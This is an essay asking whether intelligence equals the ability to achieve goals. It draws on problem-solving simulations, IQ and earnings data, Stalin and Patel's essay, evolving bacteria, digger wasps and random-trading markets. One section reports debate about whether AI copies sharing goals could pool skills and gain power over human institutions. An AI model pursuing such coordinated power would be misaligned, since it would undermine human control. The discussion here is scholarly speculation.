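Their results seemed to support them. In the Lohhausen study, the ability to stay calm in a difficult situation and to switch easily between analysing details and looking at the whole predicted which mayors succeeded, while IQ did not. Dörner also observed that people overwhelmed by a complex system reflect less on what they are doing, act hastily, take more risks and break more rules. They also adopt sweeping theories and stop testing them. Someone who is excellent at puzzles in a quiet exam room could still do all of this.

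### Why the early correlations were so low

Some researchers took the near-zero correlations as proof of a separate ability, which they named *operative intelligence*. But a score that doesn't measure anything well can also fail to correlate with intelligence. Süß and Kretzschmar point out that nobody had shown that performance in the simulations predicted success elsewhere, as a real ability should.

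Unreliable scoring was probably a large part of the problem. Most participants ran a simulation only once, and a single attempt is a poor measure of skill. If the true correlation between intelligence and skill were 0.5, but only 20% of the variation in scores reflected skill, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.5 × √0.2, or 0.22. In a study of 30 people, they could easily mistake that for zero. *The Impact of Symmetry* also attributes the early results to unreliable scores and flaws in the simulations' design, and reports moderate to large correlations in later simulations that avoided these problems.

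Vague goals made scores harder to interpret. A mayor who spends the town's savings on housing may have achieved their goal and still get a poor score from researchers who care about the budget. Giving everyone a single precise target solves this, but Süß and Kretzschmar acknowledge that it makes the simulation less realistic, because real problems rarely have one.

Prior knowledge also affects performance, since someone who has studied economics starts the Tailorshop with an advantage that a reasoning test does not measure. The choice of intelligence test can hide a connection between intelligence and performance, because a general IQ score includes abilities that help little in running a factory, such as memorising lists.

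Süß and Kretzschmar report a study that dealt with most of these problems. In 1990, 137 students from Berlin high schools took a long intelligence test and tests of their knowledge. They then managed two different shirt factories, each for a simulated year, and were scored on their total assets at the end. Their results in the two factories correlated at 0.67, so the scores were fairly reliable.

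| Measured before the students ran the factories | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| General intelligence | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 0.34 |
| Knowledge of economics | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of the Tailorshop itself | 0.51 |

Reasoning predicted success better than general intelligence did, and knowledge of how the Tailorshop factory worked predicted it best. Once the researchers controlled for this knowledge, reasoning had no significant direct effect. It helped mainly because good reasoners knew more about the factory by the time they took charge. They may have learned more economics in earlier years, or been better at using what they knew to make good guesses about an unfamiliar business.

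These students already knew the Tailorshop somewhat, having explored it in a similar study a year earlier. Süß and Kretzschmar therefore also report a study of 152 university students who ran a simulated forestry company. The simulation had 85 variables, and its designers gave the trees, pests and fertilisers abstract names so that real knowledge of forestry would be little help. Reasoning again predicted performance, and no other part of the intelligence test usefully improved the prediction.

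### A moderate correlation

Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, analysed 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance in managing simulations. This is much too high to support the early claim that the two are unrelated, but too low for them to be the same thing. At that level, intelligence accounts for about 19% of the variance in performance. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 36 of every 100 people in the top half for intelligence are in the bottom half for managing the simulation.

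The average combines types of simulation with very different correlations. Süß and Kretzschmar report a correlation of 0.34 for realistic simulations like the Tailorshop and 0.58 for a newer kind that uses many very small systems. Each person completes several of the small systems, which makes the scores more reliable, and prior knowledge doesn't help with them.

Dörner and Funke object that these small systems are hardly complex. Some involve working out a simple ticket machine or MP3 player, rather than managing a company or governing a town. Dörner and Funke worry that researchers have made the tasks easier to score by removing what made them worth studying. If so, the correlation of 0.58 may be high partly because the tasks now more closely resemble the puzzles in an intelligence test. The lower figure for realistic simulations is probably more relevant to achieving goals in everyday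 life, although unreliable scoring may be making it too low.

Researchers also disagree about whether the simulations measure anything that intelligence tests miss. Dörner and Funke mention that one set of small systems predicted school grades slightly better than reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices could alone. But *The Impact of Symmetry* describes more recent work in which complex problem solving correlated more strongly with a broader measure of intelligence and had no predictive value beyond it. Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that there isn't enough evidence for a separate ability.

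This dispute matters less than it may seem for comparing goal achievement with puzzle-solving, because people can differ in how well they run a factory for reasons other than a further mental ability, such as prior knowledge, reactions to pressure and luck. In the Berlin study, reasoning and knowledge together explained only 32% of the variance in performance.

### What practice teaches

Knowledge of how the system responds was the best predictor of performance in the Tailorshop, and racegoers and Go players presumably gain the same kind of knowledge through long practice. People in a stable field can build it up over many years and then rarely have to work out anything new, but people facing an unfamiliar system have to acquire it in a few hours, and there good reasoners have an advantage.

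Some of this knowledge may be hard to put into words. In experiments with a simulated sugar factory, the people who controlled production best could do so without explicit knowledge of how the factory worked. In the Tailorshop, however, Süß and Kretzschmar found that students who could describe the system correctly also tended to manage it better. They suggest that a realistic setting encourages people to form explicit theories instead of learning by trial and error.

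What people learn also depends on their goal at the time. Süß and Kretzschmar describe experiments in which some participants explored a system with a specific goal and others without one. Both groups later did equally well at that goal, but the people who had explored freely did better when the researchers set a new one. Presumably they had learned how the system worked, while the others had mostly learned which actions led to one result. Racegoers who have practised the same kind of forecast for years may likewise have learned mainly what to do at the track, which would help explain why they couldn't use their knowledge elsewhere until someone pointed out the similarities.

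## Rulers and the rich: success through position and cooperation

Expert racegoers and Go players rely on their own knowledge, while a head of government relies far more on other people to collect taxes, build bridges and fight wars. A leader can therefore change the world without being especially good at puzzles. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this to argue against defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

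### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel considers all three competent and clever, but thinks nobody who imagines a superintelligent AI is picturing a more extreme Trump. Patel concluded that the definition described power rather than intelligence, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

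Patel then considers the other common meaning of intelligence, skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes. The most powerful people don't have the most of this skill either. Patel guesses that extreme power might correlate even less with it than with height, and notes that physicists don't run the world.

According to Patel, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel thinks strategy games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this, because their designers set out to isolate and reward individual reasoning.

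The remark about physicists is weaker evidence than it sounds, because exceptional people are rare. Suppose a country has 100 exceptional puzzle-solvers and 5,000 good ones, and that 5% of the exceptional ones and 1% of the good ones reach high office. That gives 5 exceptional officeholders and 50 good ones. Ten out of eleven of these officeholders are therefore not exceptional puzzle-solvers, even though exceptional puzzle-solvers are five times as likely as good ones to reach office.

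Lucas Klein, a commenter on Patel's essay, similarly argued that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter. Klein also asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If the answer is no, rulers are probably not effective but unintelligent agents. They may be much worse at puzzles than physicists but still better than most people.

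### A ruler without the office

Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't clearly put Stalin at the top. It measures how well an agent would do across many environments, and Stalin's army and secret police were part of his environment, not of him. A fair comparison between Stalin and a physicist would put both in charge of the Soviet Union, then both in a strange town with no money or connections, and then both in many other situations. Without his office, Stalin could not have achieved most of the goals he achieved by giving orders. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website made the related point that the president of a stable nuclear power inherits enormous leverage that does not come purely from that person's own thinking. Another way to allow for such advantages is to divide an agent's success by the resources it used.

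Rulers also have other people solve puzzles for them. If a dictator orders a dam and engineers work out how to build it, the dictator has reached a goal, but it took a lot of puzzle-solving by the engineers. The agent that built the dam is arguably the whole state, which employs many good puzzle-solvers.

Still, Stalin was a cobbler's son and had to win the office before he could use it. He had to judge what rivals wanted, whom to promote and when to break an alliance. Another of Patel's readers, Deepika Yadav, objected that the essay treats intelligence as mainly abstract, scientific or technical ability, when power often depends on a wider set of abilities. If skill at judging people counts as intelligence, Stalin may have had an unusual amount of it. That would make the goal-based definition more plausible, but it would also mean that puzzle tests like Raven's matrices miss part of what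 the definition covers.

Stalin may also have risen to power by luck. One reader thought that we can learn almost nothing from this history because it happened only once, and other highly driven people could easily have led the Soviet Union instead. Many people sought power in revolutionary Russia, so Stalin's success is weak evidence of skill, as with a lottery winner. He then kept power for about a quarter of a century, which is harder to explain by luck, though by then he had the resources of the state.

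### Trevithick and the wealth of nations

Patel's example of the opposite case, ability without success, is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. Patel adds that 18th- and 19th-century Britain had many people like Trevithick, and that this helped it set up a global empire.

Trevithick achieved the goal of building the engine, so he is a counterexample only if he also wanted to prosper from it. Finnish data suggest that puzzle-solving helps with inventing. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites patent research in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a test based on Raven's matrices were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

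Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel also points out that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, whereas a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel's explanation is that a person's intelligence also benefits others. Patel thinks people in a smarter society save more and cooperate more readily, which makes it possible to produce semiconductors or a space shuttle.

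Much of this work uses national IQ averages compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn. Critics object that some come from small or unrepresentative samples and that others are guesses based on neighbouring countries. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because richer countries can afford better schooling, food and health care, all of which may raise test scores. Averages can change quickly. Terviö reports that, before the Finnish military rescaled its test, the average on its nine-point scale rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 for men born in the mid-1970s. That is a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 IQ points.

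IQ and income can correlate more strongly across countries than across individuals because luck largely averages out over millions of people. So even with perfect data, a stronger correlation across countries would not prove that intelligence benefits others. Better evidence would be that an extra IQ point goes with a larger rise in income for a whole country than for one person within it.

### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

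There are too few rulers to study statistically, but there are plenty of high earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared Swedish men's average wages over 11 years around the age of 40 with their scores on a compulsory military test taken at 18 or 19. The sample contained 59,387 men, according to the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023).

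Better-paid men generally had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2–3% (Linköping University, 2023). Scores also stopped rising among the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

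Keuschnigg and colleagues expected something like this because of family advantages and luck, which can build on itself. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes an earlier simulation by Denrell and Liu in which each success made the next one more likely. The most able agents gained little from this, because they would have succeeded most of the time anyway. Moderately able agents were much more common, and some had early luck that grew into a long run of successes. As a result, the most successful agents were less able on average than slightly less successful ones. The simulation shows one way the Swedish pattern could have arisen, but it doesn't show whether top earners in Sweden were in fact lucky.

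The dip at the very top is based on only about 590 men, and Wash Park Prophet points out that wages may be a poor measure of success for people who make their money from businesses they own.

Similar records from Finland do not show a plateau. Terviö looked at earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, using 336,000 men in the most restricted sample. The Finnish curve is much like the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners, but then gets steeper. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored on average at about the 68th percentile on the test, while the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th. Including income from the men's own businesses made little difference. Terviö suggested that future top earners in Sweden might have put less effort into the test, or that the two countries might distinguish earnings from investment income differently, but considered the discrepancy a mystery.

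Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, found nearly the same pattern in Norway as in Finland. Among more than 350,000 men in each country, the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher on average than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1% (Marginal Revolution, *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024).

These samples are much larger than the Swedish one and come from two countries, so they are probably a better guide to whether ability keeps rising with pay. But in all three countries, the average ability of the top 1% is around one standard deviation above the typical man's, which is clearly good but far from extraordinary.

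Bratsberg and colleagues also found that some high-scoring men had very low earnings, but hardly any of the top earners had the lowest scores. Very high pay therefore seems to require at least moderate puzzle-solving ability, or something that usually accompanies it, but high ability doesn't guarantee high pay. Low recorded earnings don't always mean failure, however. Terviö notes that Finns who move abroad without telling the authorities appear in the records with almost no earnings.

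The Finnish military also gives conscripts a personality test of 218 yes-or-no questions, covering traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Scores on this test rose with earnings in almost the same way as cognitive scores did, although the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.41. This fits Klein's and Yadav's view that success also depends on traits that puzzles don't measure.

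Pay can also rise because of where someone works. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) used Swedish and American data to study the huge growth in financial-sector wages over recent decades. They found no evidence that finance workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top, and concluded that these workers were capturing *rents*, or pay beyond what it would take to attract them. This suggests that people in finance came to earn more without getting better at solving puzzles.

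### Why higher income may not bring more wealth

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, examined wealth as well as income, using a national survey that had followed the same Americans since 1979. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), the study covered 7,403 people and used their scores on a military aptitude test to measure IQ. The financial data came from the 2004 survey, when the participants were around 40.

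A Macmillan textbook gives the correlation between test scores and income as 0.30. After controlling for other factors, Zagorsky found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth, meaning what people own minus what they owe.

The result for wealth depends heavily on those controls. *IQ and Wealth* (2007), a post on the blog Fat Knowledge, quotes *New Scientist* figures calculated without them. People with an IQ of 120 had a median net worth of almost $128,000, compared with $58,000 for people with an IQ of 100. The gap disappeared when Zagorsky compared people with similar schooling, jobs, inheritances and marital histories. But if clever people get rich by staying in school longer and finding better jobs, comparing only people with similar schooling and jobs hides most of the benefit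 of intelligence.

Zagorsky's study suggests that among people with similar education and work, the more intelligent don't end up wealthier, though it does not show that intelligence is useless for getting rich. Zagorsky suspected that they save less. Intelligence did not reliably keep people out of financial trouble either. About 12% of people with an IQ of 90 had reached the limit on a credit card, compared with 5.4% of those with an IQ of 115, but the figure rose to 6% among people above 125.

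Income and wealth are also imperfect measures of goal achievement, because not everyone tries to maximise them. Zagorsky joked that university car parks contain few Rolls-Royces. The University of Liverpool's *Are rich people more intelligent?* points out that some very intelligent people choose less well-paid work, such as research, because they find it more rewarding.

### When being less clever wins trust

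If success depends on other people's cooperation, being visibly clever can be a disadvantage. Linch Zhang gives the example of an agent that wins trust by proving it is less clever.

A shop owner might have to choose between two managers, only one of whom is clever enough to steal $50,000 a year without anyone noticing. The owner knows which one is clever but not whether that manager is honest, and puts the chance of theft at one in two. The expected loss is $25,000 a year, so the clever manager is worth hiring only if they would bring in at least that much more than the other. Otherwise the less clever manager gets the job, even if the clever one would never have stolen anything.

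This advantage disappears if the owner can audit the accounts, since the clever manager can then be trusted too. It also depends on the owner being able to tell who is clever. Zhang noted that an agent smart enough to pass for a less clever one would count as smarter under either definition of intelligence. Zhang's example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives a reason why better puzzle-solving might sometimes make an agent less successful, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

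A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast website bets that Trump would have been much worse at gaining power with 10 more IQ points. They argue that pausing to think in a televised debate looks like weakness, and that less intelligent people rely more on instinct. The correlations among Nordic earners don't support this as a general rule, though politics may reward different things from the labour market.

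### Copies that cooperate with each other

Patel is mainly concerned with AI. Developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel argues that skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. Patel accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But Patel expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

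A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay replied that technical and social skill may be separate only in people. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics, and a politician may not know what physics makes possible. People therefore have to pool their abilities, and whoever is best placed to direct the others gains power. An AI trained on the right data could have both kinds of understanding, and thousands of its copies could work towards the same goals. Klein likewise considers a single AI to be a collective already, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned.

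Another reader questioned whether comparisons among people are relevant, suggesting that the gap between people and a superintelligent AI might be more like the gap between people and lions. This is a good objection to using Stalin and the physicists as evidence. Selection narrowed the range of ability among West Point cadets, and all human beings may likewise occupy a narrow part of the possible range. If so, we could not infer from a weak relationship between intelligence and power among people that the relationship is also weak far outside the human range.

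Copies of one AI might also avoid much of the work that politicians do to win trust, if the copies really share the same goals. They would still need people's cooperation for anything people control, such as courts, banks and armies.

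## Natural selection and bacteria: results without a mind

Unlike rulers and high earners, viruses have no minds, yet they multiply almost everywhere that anything lives. *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of questions and answers about advanced AI, adopted Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A reader of the forum LessWrong objected, asking whether this definition makes viruses and cockroaches more intelligent than people. They feed and multiply in more environments than people do, except perhaps in space.

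Part of the objection depends on comparing a huge group of organisms with a single species. Viruses as a group are nearly everywhere, but each kind of virus can multiply only inside the cells of certain hosts. The German cockroach lives almost entirely in heated buildings.

### A wide range of goals

Someone else in the discussion proposed the "easy fix" of defining intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of *goals* in a wide range of environments. This fits the usual view of what is special about people. *General intelligence* contrasts bees and beavers, which are born with instincts for building hives and dams, with a human who looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

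But goals are hard to count. A cockroach that eats bread, soap and glue could have three goals or one, and a person who only wants to be happy could have one goal or thousands. Another commenter objected that an agent lives in a single world and pursues a single goal, so what matters is whether it can solve unexpected subproblems. But that would bring the goal-based definition much closer to one based on puzzle-solving ability.

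Legg and Hutter's formal definition doesn't need the repair, because its environments include rewards and so already cover a wide range of goals. A cockroach would do well in environments that reward finding crumbs and badly in those that reward almost anything else. The objection applies only to a loose reading of the one-sentence version.

Natural selection, which produced the cockroach, is a harder case. It has produced venom, wings, eyes and sonar, which solve very different problems, and it works in oceans, deserts and animals' intestines. Requiring a wider range of goals therefore does not obviously exclude it.

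### Solutions without foresight

Natural selection requires only that organisms copy themselves, that the copies sometimes differ, and that some variants leave more copies than others. If a mutation gives a rabbit in a cold place slightly thicker fur, the rabbit is more likely to survive the winter and have young with thick fur. Over many generations, thick fur becomes normal. Nothing in this process represents the cold or compares possible coats. Survival is the check that separates successful variants from failed ones.

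Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, used standard formulas from population genetics to show how inefficient natural selection is. Suppose animals with a certain mutation have 1.03 times as many offspring on average as those without it. This 3% advantage (*s* = 0.03) is large for a mutation. The chance that the mutation spreads through the whole population is about 2*s*, or 6%. If it does, spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 100,000, that is 2 × 11.51/0.03, or about 768 generations.

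The chance is so low because a new mutation starts in one individual, which may die childless for unrelated reasons. If the number of offspring varies randomly around an average of 1.03, following a Poisson distribution, the chance of having none is e^(−1.03), so 36% of these helpful mutations vanish after one generation.

The 2*s* rule follows from the same assumption. Let *p* be the chance that the mutation's line of descent never dies out. The line dies out only if every offspring's line does, which gives 1 − *p* = e^(−(1+*s*)*p*). When *s* and *p* are small, the right-hand side is roughly 1 − (1+*s*)*p* + *p*²/2. Cancelling terms leaves *sp* = *p*²/2, so *p* = 2*s*. Solving the original equation exactly gives 5.8% instead of 6%.

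A commenter in *seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways* gives a more precise formula that includes the population size, *N*: (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)). It implies that selection is unreliable in small populations, where harmful mutations can spread by luck. Among 50 animals, a mutation that reduces offspring by 1% has about a 0.3% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a mutation that makes no difference.

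A helpful mutation that disappears may occur again, but Yudkowsky estimates that this takes about a hundred generations in a population of a million. Each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, so it would take about 17 occurrences on average, or 1,700 generations, before one spread.

Natural selection is limited more by its lack of foresight than by its slowness. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* describes a mutation B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have mutation A. If 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is only 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, B's chance rises to 10%. Selection cannot keep B in reserve until A is common, whereas a human programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon.

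One commenter under Yudkowsky's post replied that blind trials may still be worthwhile if each one takes little enough time and few enough resources. Another pointed out that computer programs that imitate evolution work when good solutions tend to lie close together, so that small changes can lead from one to the next. Trials in bacteria take little time and few resources, since the cells are tiny and can divide in under an hour.

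### Bacteria on a giant plate

In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) made this process visible. They filled a dish measuring 120 by 60 centimetres with bands of nutrient jelly. The outer bands contained no antibiotic, and the dose rose in steps towards the centre. A layer of softer jelly on top let bacteria swim. They placed ordinary *E. coli* in the outer bands and photographed the dish at regular intervals.

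The bacteria used up the food around them and swam towards fresh food until they reached a dose at which they could not grow. Eventually, a mutant that could tolerate the dose appeared along the stalled front. Its descendants spread into the next band, where food was plentiful, and stopped at the next boundary until another mutation let some through.

The researchers ran the experiment with two antibiotics. The doses below are multiples of the lowest dose that stops the original strain from growing.

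| Antibiotic | Doses, from edge to centre | Time to adapt to the highest dose | Increase in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim | 0, 3, 30, 300, 3,000 | 10 days | 10,000-fold |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0, 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 | 12 days | 100,000-fold |

Later experiments produced similar results with other drugs. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, *E. coli* reached the highest dose of ampicillin within nine days and became more than 400 times as resistant.

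The problem was new to the bacteria, since chemists had invented both of the drugs that Baym's team used. But no single bacterium solved it. A bacterium can sense food and swim towards it, but it cannot represent the plate, the drug or the higher doses ahead. The bacteria that got through inherited a mutation that helped them resist the drug, or acquired one by chance.

The bacteria also evolved some solutions that the researchers had not known about. The gene that mutated most often was the obvious one, which makes the enzyme that trimethoprim blocks. But three genes that biologists did not usually associate with resistance to the drug also mutated repeatedly. When the researchers disabled these genes in the original strain, its resistance increased.

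This hardly counts as puzzle-solving. Someone who solves a matrix problem uses the figures on the page to rule out wrong answers before responding. The bacteria had no information about the drug until they were exposed to it, and random mutation did not favour the genes that mattered. The population succeeded because it was large enough for many mutations to occur, and because any bacterium that could survive in the next band had no competition for the food there.

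The method failed when the steps were too large. Without intermediate bands, the bacteria could not spread from a drug-free area into one with 3,000 times the original limit for trimethoprim, or 2,000 times for ciprofloxacin, although they had passed both levels on the graded plates. One intermediate band let them adapt, but too strong a dose there held them back. High resistance usually took several mutations, and each had to help immediately.

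Many mutants that were highly resistant to ciprofloxacin also went to waste because they appeared behind the front, where their relatives had eaten the food and blocked the way. When Baym and colleagues moved some of these mutants ahead of the front, as a planner trying to get the population across would have done, the mutants grew at a dose that the bacteria at the front could not tolerate.

### The wasp that was said to repeat itself forever

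Selection has also shaped the behaviour of individual animals. Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* are a famous example of behaviour that looks intelligent but supposedly isn't. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of a burrow, goes inside as if to check it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular story, she never learns to skip the check, even after forty repetitions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word *sphexish* for this mechanical behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

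In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested wasps of the same species in another colony, which dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, later tested a related wasp on several days, and each time it skipped the check after four to seven repetitions. Dean Wooldridge, the engineer whose 1963 book brought the story to cognitive scientists, left out the Peckhams' result, although he probably took the story from a book that described both in the same paragraph.

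In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the check all 15 times, and ten broke the routine by pulling the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. So the popular story is exaggerated, but nearly two-fifths of the wasps behaved much as it describes.

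Repeating the check may also make sense. Brockmann thought prey could easily get stuck if the wasp pulled it in backwards without going inside first. Another researcher, Walter Teschner, noticed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round. He also watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep slope, where caterpillars tend to slide away. After failing six times to grab its caterpillar quickly enough, the wasp solved the problem in a new way on its seventh attempt. It held the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and used its legs as a brake while turning round.

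### Can innate behaviour be intelligent?

The *Sphex* story appeals to people who think that behaviour is either intelligent or innate. Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, calls this the "Standard View" and rejects it. This view holds that intelligent animals use imagination, planning and an understanding of cause and effect, while other animals follow inborn routines or learn simple associations, and fail when conditions change.

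Some animals do fail in this way. A desert ant that has found food runs straight back to its nest, even from hundreds of metres away. But if an experimenter moves the ant before it sets off, it still runs the same distance in the same direction and searches for the nest in the wrong place.

Other animals have several inborn methods and are harder to confuse. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, note that bees navigate by landmarks, by the sun's position, by polarised light on overcast days, and by tracking their own speed and direction. They call an animal like this a "Resilient Expert". A nematode worm, by contrast, survives with a "Resilient Idiot" approach because its goals are simple and its surroundings are stable. The worm is very close to an effective but unintelligent agent, although they do not report how such animals do on new problems.

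Halina's strongest evidence is that inborn mechanisms can help animals deal with things they have never seen. Ducklings follow the first moving thing they see, usually their mother. In one experiment, researchers showed each newly hatched duckling a pair of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. When the ducklings later saw new objects, they preferred pairs with the same relation, matching or differing, as the first pair. Recognising a relation between unfamiliar objects is part of what Raven's matrices require, and the ducklings did it with almost no experience.

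Even cockroaches may be more flexible than the LessWrong objection assumes. Halina cites researchers who include them, along with honeybees, among animals that can link new combinations of sights, smells and actions, and build further associations on these. Halina goes too far in calling the *Sphex* story a myth, given that 12 of Brockmann's 31 wasps never broke the routine. But the broader argument is sound. Showing that a behaviour is innate doesn't show that the animal is bad at new problems, which researchers have to test separately. The argument applies less well to viruses, which don't learn during their lives.

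Natural selection produced the wasp's routine by preserving useful variations without understanding any of them. So although the wasp did not invent its routine, it differs from an agent that follows a clever adviser, because its success does not depend on someone else's puzzle-solving.

### What counts as having a goal

These cases matter only if the wasp and the bacteria have goals. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *What is artificial intelligence?*, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. This definition doesn't specify what it takes to have a goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, regards goals as essential to intelligence, and said in an interview reposted in Moontower's *what is intelligence?* that something without goals is just a "behaving system".

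Sutton borrows Dennett's idea that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. Matuschak summarises the idea in *Rich Sutton* as saying that a system seeks a goal if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanism. Someone living in a house can best understand the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

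The opposing view is that natural selection has no goal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that evolution is not meant to produce complex organisms, and that single-celled creatures that eat rock are probably better equipped to survive in this universe than people are. Yudkowsky writes of "evolutions" in the plural, because the evolution of foxes works against the evolution of rabbits. If foxes catch all the rabbits, natural selection as a whole has not failed, because its result is whatever survives.

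For the population on the plate, by contrast, anyone can define success in advance as growth in the band with the highest dose. The bacteria achieved this when the dose rose gradually but not when it rose all at once. Whether to call it the population's goal depends on who is asking. A doctor may find it useful to think of bacteria as trying to get round a drug, since this is a good reason not to give too weak a dose. A biologist who wants to know why the most resistant mutants stayed behind the front has to think about food and space, because a population that was trying to cross would not have blocked them. The bacteria are therefore an effective but unintelligent agent for the doctor but not for the biologist, which makes them a weak counterexample to the claim that reaching goals requires puzzle-solving.

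The wasp is more clearly an agent. Brockmann repeatedly moved the prey to different places around the burrow, and most of the wasps kept finding it and bringing it back. This behavior is easiest to predict by supposing that the wasp is trying to stock its nest. It is less clear that the wasp is unintelligent, since a third of those Brockmann tested found a way out of the routine.

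## Random traders in a market: success supplied by the rules

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, describes markets whose traders were computer programs that named prices at random. Unlike natural selection, these programs could not preserve what worked, yet together they captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did.

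The programs traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers can name a price they will pay (a bid) and sellers a price they will accept (an ask) at any time. A trade takes place as soon as a bid is at least as high as an ask. The New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange use versions of this system. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people trading this way soon arrive at the *equilibrium price*, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. They do so even though nobody knows what the good is worth to anyone else.

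### One line of code

Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the result came out of a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University. The students first traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted their teacher to enter a program too, so Sunder and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and the good's value to that buyer. The program had no memory and learned nothing. Its only restriction was that it could not propose a trade at a loss.

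Theory predicted a price of $82 to $86 in this market, and the students' prices had quickly settled in the low eighties. When 12 copies of the random program traded, prices varied more but also came close to the prediction, and the market captured about 99% of the possible gains, as it had with the students. Sunder and Gode assumed the software was faulty and spent months checking it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

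The 99% figure measures *allocative efficiency*, the total gain from trade as a share of the maximum possible. If a buyer who values a good at 10 buys it for 6 from a seller whose cost is 3, the buyer gains 4 and the seller gains 3. The total would be 7 at any price, because changing the price only moves money between them. Efficiency therefore depends only on who trades.

The 1993 paper tested five markets with different values and costs. Niu and Parsons (2009), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, reprint the average efficiencies, in per cent:

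| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

Across the five markets, the random traders averaged 78% when they could trade at a loss and 99% when they could not. People averaged 98%, slightly less than the restricted programs, because they did much worse in the fifth market.

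### Why bad trades are rare

A market with three buyers and three sellers shows how random bids can produce such good results. Each buyer wants one unit, and each seller has one to sell.

| Buyers' values | Sellers' costs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 |

The best outcome is for the buyers with values of 10 and 8 to buy from the sellers with costs of 3 and 5, for a total gain of (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10. The other buyer and seller should stay out because the buyer values the good at only 4 and the seller's cost is 9.

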